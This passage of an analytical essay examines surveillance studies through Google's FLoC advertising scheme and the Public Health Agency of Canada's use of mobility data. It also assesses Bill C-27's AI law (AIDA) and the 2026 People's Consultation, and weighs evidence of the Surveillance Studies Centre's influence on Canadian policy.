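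The claim about inference seems too broad, since a shopkeeper who guesses a customer's politics has hardly breached anyone's privacy. The redlining argument is stronger because it concerns how companies treat people, and it would hold even if FLoC had kept everyone anonymous. It is a clear case of possible group harm, but it was a prediction made without data on which groups would see which advertisements. Gabriel Nicholas, a technology policy researcher outside the Centre, also objected to FLoC's "hyper-narrow focus on individual privacy" in *Google privacy and FLoC lamb or wolf in sheep's clothing*, and called for new laws to deal with collective harms.

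FLoC turned out to be weak even at protecting individuals. IAPP's *Research reviews Google's claims about FLoCs* (2022) describes a computer simulation from the *Deeper Learning* project that tested Google's claims, including that cohort numbers would protect anonymity. A separate study, *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022), used real browsing histories from more than 90,000 American devices and estimated that a tracker could single out more than half of users after three weeks and more than 95% after four.

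The tracker would do this by recording each browser's sequence of cohorts. If Chrome completely reshuffled two million browsers among 1,000 cohorts of 2,000 each week, only about two browsers on average would share any given two-week sequence, and a third week would nearly always separate them. Real browsing habits change more slowly, so identification takes longer.

### What became of the scheme

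Google abandoned FLoC in January 2022. Eliot and Murakami Wood thought regulation was central to its failure, and suggested that a US bill to ban surveillance advertising may have been the final factor. European law is a better explanation than the bill, because the bill's sponsors announced it only about a week before news of FLoC's replacement. Google held back from testing FLoC in the European Union, and Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that putting users into cohorts could require their freely given consent. Consent rules can therefore obstruct a scheme before it starts, even though they do little once people have agreed.

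Two successors followed, Topics and Protected Audience. With Topics, the browser worked out a user's broad interests and told advertisers some of them, occasionally giving a random answer to disguise the real ones. With Protected Audience, the browser itself ran the auction for each advertising space. In mid-2024 Google decided to leave third-party cookies on by default. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google was retiring both successors, partly because few businesses used them. Grib and colleagues found that Protected Audience had already gone from about 8% of popular sites to almost none in the summer before the announcement, while about three-quarters of sites still used third-party cookies.

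The starting claim of *Deeper Learning* was therefore premature, at least for web advertising. Federated learning has found other uses. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Privacy preserving federated learning future challenges and opportunities* (2024) describes plans for national registries to study rare childhood cancers together without transferring patients' data. But keeping data where it is does not determine what the finished model is used for, and according to UKAuthority, Britain's Open Data Institute has warned that the main users might be large companies seeking to personalize services and raise profits.

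### The *Screening Surveillance* films

Looping suggests that public understanding matters even if consent is inadequate, because what people know affects how they behave. The Centre tried to reach the public through *Screening Surveillance*, a series of short, research-based films set in the near future. According to Queen's University, the Centre launched the series at the Screening Room in April 2019. One film, *A Model Employee*, illustrates looping through a restaurant worker who has to wear a tracking wristband and tries to fool it.

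Lyon thinks people form their ideas about surveillance partly from films and news, so fiction suits his theory. He credits the television series *Black Mirror* with alerting viewers to the dangers of digital surveillance. The effect of the Centre's own films is unknown, because neither its description of them nor the university's notice of the launch includes audience figures or any measure of what viewers learned.

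According to openparliament.ca, federal privacy commissioner Philippe Dufresne told a parliamentary committee that nine in ten Canadians are already concerned about their privacy, so raising concern would not be much of a test. A better test would be whether viewers could afterwards explain how a profile might affect someone's job or medical care, and whom that person could hold responsible.

### The objection from political economy

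Marxist critics of surveillance studies, including Brendan McQuade and Christian Fuchs, object that attention to culture and experience obscures ownership, class and state power. Lyon's wording gives them some support. He wrote in 2017 that "we collude as never before in our own surveillance," which suggests that a teenager who posts a photograph and the company that owns the platform are partners.

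The history of Google's schemes also supports the critics. Google owned the browser, a dominant advertising business and an analytics service that ran on more than 28 million websites. In late November 2025, use of Shared Storage, another of its tools for replacing cookies, fell from about 19% of popular sites to almost none. Grib and colleagues traced the drop to a single company, Google's own DoubleClick, so users' beliefs about surveillance did not cause it.

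Lyon does not deny this. He wrote in 2025 that anyone who neglects the political and economic context misunderstands surveillance, and he cited both McQuade and Fuchs on class. The objection also does not fit the Centre's later work well. Eliot and Murakami Wood studied Google through patents, company filings and investor calls, and they pointed out that Fuchs had anticipated much of Zuboff's argument in 2012.

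The best reply is that ownership leaves much unexplained. Snowden's documents described the same agencies and companies to everyone, yet some were outraged and others reassured. Parents, drivers and neighbours also watch one another without orders from any company. And people's responses matter politically, because a government is unlikely to restrict a profitable business if voters see nothing wrong with it.

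This reply justifies studying culture, but the critics are right that the organizations that own and run a system should answer for it, since they can change it and its users mostly cannot. Lyon underrated regulation and law as means of enforcing that duty when he wrote that they "struggle in vain" to keep up with change. European privacy law helped keep FLoC out of Europe, and Grib and colleagues suspect that only regulation could now force advertisers to adopt more private methods.

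## Data justice and Canadian AI regulation

Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Jonathan Cable used the term data justice, which Lyon later borrowed, in a 2016 article about British activists after the Snowden disclosures. They found that opposition to surveillance had become a specialist concern of people who promoted encryption or lobbied for privacy law. Activists campaigning on other social issues rarely treated surveillance as their problem. Dencik and colleagues hoped the idea of data justice would bring these campaigns together.

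Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance, gave the term a more exact meaning in 2017. Her account has three parts:

- *Visibility.* People should be able to appear in the data that guides decisions, and also to keep information private.
- *Engagement with technology.* They should share in the benefits of data and be free to refuse particular technologies.
- *Non-discrimination.* They should be able to challenge bias, and someone should have the duty to prevent it.

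Lyon borrowed Taylor's wording when he wrote that data is how people are "made visible, represented, and treated".

Taylor's first demand separates data justice from most privacy arguments because it can require an organization to collect more data. Phone location records, for example, undercount households whose members share a phone, so a health agency that relies on them may send too few services to poor districts. But the demand also protects people who want to stay out of the records. Taylor identifies this conflict but doesn't settle it, so it has to be decided case by case.

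### Can privacy law deal with group harm?

The media theorist Felix Stalder argued in a 2002 essay that privacy is not the antidote to surveillance. He thought of privacy as a bubble around each person, which people could not maintain while living among countless databases. They also could not sensibly weigh every request for their data. He wanted them to demand accountability from the organizations that gained power from that data.

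Colin Bennett, a political scientist who later co-edited *Transparent Lives*, defended privacy in 2011, arguing that its critics had attacked too narrow a version of it. Privacy law also makes organizations limit what they collect, state their purposes and answer to commissioners. These duties protect everyone in a database, including people who never complain. Privacy already has more laws, officials and campaigners behind it than any rival idea.

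Both men want powerful organizations to answer for what they do. In Canadian federal law, that duty begins with information about an identifiable person. De-identified data has had direct identifiers such as names removed, though re-identification may still be possible. If an agency makes re-identification unlikely enough, the Privacy Act no longer applies, regardless of how the agency then treats the groups in the data.

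Lyon tried to keep both ideas in *Beyond Big Data Surveillance*, the 2022 report on the Centre's last large project. He summarized four findings for Klassen:

- The imbalance that *Transparent Lives* identified persists, since people know almost nothing about how organizations use their data.
- Surveillance has become tangled, as organizations reuse data for new purposes. During the pandemic, for example, Canadian police sometimes had access to public health data.
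- The laws date from an early computer age and do not suit a society of smartphones.
- Surveillance makes life worse for some vulnerable groups, especially women, Black people and Indigenous people.

Lyon made three recommendations: "persist with privacy, add data justice", increase collaboration, and raise public awareness. In a news release, Queen's University (2022) worded the first differently, calling for a move "beyond privacy protection" to data rights and data justice. The version Lyon gave Klassen fits his other work better, since he has called privacy valuable but only a partial response to surveillance.

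### The mobility-data case

In December 2021 the National Post reported that the Public Health Agency of Canada had used location data from 33 million mobile devices to follow people's movements during lockdown. The story is available in a blog repost, *Canada's public health agency admits it tracked 33 million mobile devices* (Dissent, 2021). The agency later gave a lower figure of just under 14 million people. About nine million were Telus telephone subscribers, and data on the other five million or so came through BlueDot, a company that analyzes outbreaks.

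The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the collection and use of de-identified mobility data* (2023) explains how the Telus arrangement worked:

1. Telus recorded which cell tower each phone connected to, and when.
2. It replaced the phone's identifiers with scrambled codes.
3. Seven federal employees could query the records of individual devices on Telus's platform, but could not copy those records.
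4. They could take away only totals, each covering at least 24 hours, a census subdivision and 20 devices.

BlueDot used phone-app location data from Veraset, an American data seller, and from the company behind the Weather Network app. It gave the agency only totals.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics opened an inquiry in January 2022. On February 3, a member asked the health minister, Jean-Yves Duclos, whether the 33 million users had consented to monitoring. Duclos answered, "There was no surveillance", according to the committee's *Evidence* (2022). He reasoned that nobody could identify a person from anonymized totals.

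Lyon and Murakami Wood testified on February 14. According to the committee's *Evidence* for that day (2022), Lyon answered the minister with his broad definition of surveillance and added that surveillance of whole populations can harm groups as well as individuals. He mentioned questions of equity, justice and how others characterize a group.

He also warned about re-identification, citing research that 99.8% of Americans could be identified in a dataset with 15 demographic attributes. This was weak evidence against the agency, which took only totals from Telus's platform. The privacy commissioner's office later cited a more relevant study, in which knowing where a person was at four times was enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users. That finding applies to the device records on the platform, which is partly why the controls on access mattered.

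Murakami Wood was more favourable to the government. He saw no credible evidence that anyone had tracked individuals, and thought most of the data was probably necessary. He compared it to the long-form census, which most academics had defended against privacy objections because good policy needed it. He criticized politicians and journalists for exaggerating the case, but his main complaint was that no level of government had explained the program properly. He also considered informed consent "virtually meaningless" in large data programs.

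His best argument was a hypothetical example in which data showed that people in one Toronto suburb travelled further than everyone else. An official might conclude that they were ignoring the lockdown, when the suburb was poor and largely Black and its residents were travelling to warehouse jobs.

De-identification would not help the suburb's residents. Suppose 3,000 phones from the suburb travel a median of 18 kilometres a day, compared with 6 in the rest of the city. The group easily passes the 20-device minimum, and nobody can tell whose phones they are. If police set up checks there, the residents would still face them. Raising the minimum to 200 devices would hide individuals better but leave the suburb just as exposed.

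No witness showed that the program had caused group harm. Theresa Tam, the chief public health officer, could not name a policy that her agency had developed from the data, because the provinces received it and used it for their own purposes. The risk of group harm was therefore a reason to check how the provinces had used the data.

### What the committee and the commissioner did

The committee made 22 recommendations in *Collection and Use of Mobility Data by the Government of Canada* (2022). Several match what Lyon and Murakami Wood had asked for.

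| Point in their testimony | What the committee recommended |
|---|---|
| Tell the public more | Transparency duties in the Privacy Act, named data sources and continuing public notice |
| Offer real opt-outs, since consent often fails | Opt-outs, but also checks that companies had obtained "meaningful consent" |
| Educate the public | More spending on digital literacy and more public education |
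| Replace both federal privacy laws | Amendments to the existing laws |
| Define surveillance broadly | Nothing, though the committee quoted Lyon's definition in its report |
| Take group harm seriously | Consultation with community groups that such programs might affect disproportionately |

The match is poor evidence of influence because other witnesses made many of the same points. Daniel Therrien, then the privacy commissioner, had told the committee a week earlier that most people did not know how their data was being used. Christopher Parsons of Citizen Lab proposed the most detailed legal reforms, and both Queen's witnesses deferred to him on those reforms.

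The committee also recommended that privacy law cover de-identified and aggregated data, arguing that the risk of re-identification is never zero. This would have closed the gap implied by Stalder's argument, but for a different reason. By the committee's reasoning, a perfectly anonymous dataset would need no regulation even if officials used it to stigmatize a suburb. Parsons had suggested assessing the effects on equity whenever an agency used such data, but the committee left this out.

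The Liberal members dissented, calling the 33 million figure misleading and objecting that many of the recommendations went beyond the case. The government had already declined to suspend its request for bids to supply more mobility data, despite a vote of the House, and the request expired on February 18.

In May 2023 the privacy commissioner's office rejected all 12 complaints about the program. It asked whether there was a "serious possibility" that someone could identify an individual, and found that the safeguards had reduced the risk below that level, so the Privacy Act did not apply. The office did not examine whether the companies had collected the data lawfully, and its test did not account for harm to groups.

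Part of the office's reasoning is hard to follow. It approved BlueDot's minimum group size because it was above 11 devices, a threshold taken from an expert report in a court case. But BlueDot's minimum was only five until January 2022, when the health agency asked for 20. The minimum was therefore below the office's cited threshold for most of BlueDot's contract, though the other safeguards may still justify the office's conclusion.

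The office agreed with Murakami Wood about transparency. The government had relied on a website and a news release about BlueDot that never mentioned mobility data. Because the act imposed no duty to inform the public, the office could only recommend better communication, a recommendation the agency accepted. The office also asked Parliament for clear rules on different kinds of de-identified data. The case supports Stalder's view of the law as it stood, but Bennett could fairly answer that Parliament can change when privacy law applies.

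### AIDA and its gaps

The government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022, a month after the committee reported. One part would have replaced the federal law on commercial data. This part restricted re-identification but allowed companies to disclose de-identified data to public bodies for "socially beneficial purposes" without people's knowledge or consent. A Citizen Lab report, *Minding Your Business* (2022), recommended removing exemptions for de-identified data and returning to the definition in an earlier bill. Canadian Lawyer's *Revamp of federal privacy law fails to fix deficiencies in current legislation* covered the same gap.

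Another part was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The original bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. It defined harm as an individual's physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss.

This definition could have covered some group harm, because a lender that overcharges a whole neighbourhood causes a loss to each borrower. It would have fit less well when the damage was to a community's reputation, or when each person's loss was too small or uncertain to prove. AIDA's separate rules on biased output covered indirect discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and disability. They did not cover income, so the residents of Murakami Wood's suburb would have had to show that the system disadvantaged them by race.

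The exclusion of government mattered more. AIDA did not apply to federal institutions, so it would not have covered the RCMP's use of facial recognition or the health agency's work with mobility data. It also exempted private products under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. The Treasury Board's separate directive on automated decisions requires federal departments to assess many of their systems, but it is an internal government rule, and a person whom a department has treated unfairly needs someone outside the government to enforce it.

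Of Taylor's three demands, AIDA best met the one for non-discrimination, though only outside government. On visibility, it would have required companies to publish plain-language descriptions of high-impact systems, but not to tell people that a system had ranked them. On engagement, it gave people no general right to refuse an automated decision, and the government did little to involve them in writing the law.

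Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber of McGill University also criticized the process. In *Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), they told Parliament's industry committee that the public had no real part in drafting AIDA and that the bill ignored workers' rights. They objected to having the industry department regulate AI when it was already responsible for promoting it. The proposed AI commissioner would also have depended on the minister for any enforcement powers.

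The minister proposed amendments in 2023 that named some high-impact uses, including decisions about employment. But the bill, which would also have replaced the commercial privacy law, died when Parliament was prorogued on the prime minister's advice in January 2025.

### The 2026 People's Consultation

Campaigners were still asking for an AI law in 2026. The federal government had held a 30-day public consultation, which it called a "sprint", on its AI strategy. More than 160 civil society organizations objected to the short deadline and the prominence of industry, and in January 2026 they launched their own People's Consultation on AI.

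The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *People's Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is that coalition's submission, from March. It shows what one prominent participant wanted, though not what the whole consultation concluded. The ICLMG described AIDA as the previous government's one attempt to regulate AI in the private sector, and asked for a new law that would:

- cover both companies and government, with no exemption for national security;
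- define high-risk systems in the statute and recognize group-based harms;
- create an independent regulator;
- ban some uses outright, including social scoring, crime prediction based solely on profiling, and the mass scraping of faces from the internet.

These demands would have filled AIDA's largest gaps. One of the proposed bans may go too far, because it covers both approvals and refusals when AI makes decisions about immigration, social benefits and health. The ban would include an automated system that only approved straightforward benefit claims, even though such a system might help the people data justice aims to protect.

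The ICLMG also reported that the government had held more than 300 meetings about AIDA, of which 216 were with businesses and nine with civil society. All of them took place after the bill was introduced. In the ICLMG's view, neither the AI minister nor the industry department should lead the next consultation.

### Evidence of the Centre's influence

Researchers can influence policy to different degrees. Others may cite them, a committee may invite them to testify, officials may adopt their wording, and a government may change a rule because of their work.

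The Centre clearly achieved the first two. Brandusescu and Sieber cited *Beyond Big Data Surveillance* in their 2023 brief for the claim that the growth of data "socially sorts people". The citation was one footnote among dozens, and they used it to argue that advertisers and data brokers profit from sorting while the people sorted earn hardly anything. The ethics committee heard Lyon and Murakami Wood and quoted the example of the Toronto suburb at length.

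There is less evidence of adopted wording. The committee asked for more "public awareness and education work surrounding mobility tracking and disease surveillance initiatives", which repeats a recommendation by Martin French, a sociologist at Concordia University, almost word for word. French did his doctorate at Queen's, so this may be indirect influence, although the wording was his own.

The ICLMG's call to recognize group harm is a better test of the Centre's influence, because the two organizations have long been partners. The ICLMG wrote about agencies that categorize people by risk for immigration, work and travel, which is very close to social sorting. Yet it did not cite the Centre. It credited its account of collective rights to the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, a legal advocacy organization, and cited other briefs on AIDA for further examples.

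Some of the people it did cite had links to the Centre. Jane Bailey, a law professor who co-wrote one of those briefs, was on a panel at the 2022 conference for *Beyond Big Data Surveillance*, according to the Surveillance Studies Centre's draft programme. Andrew Clement, whose work the ICLMG cited for its criticism of the consultation, co-wrote *Transparent Lives* with ten others. The Centre may therefore have helped spread the idea of group harm through people it worked with. But lawyers and equality campaigners had their own reasons to adopt the idea, and these links do not show who persuaded whom.

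There is no comparable evidence that any rule changed. The committee's recommendations did not bind the government, and Bill C-27 never became law. The health agency did create a tool for assessing the risks of de-identified data and a working group on transparency, but it presented these as responses to the privacy commissioner.
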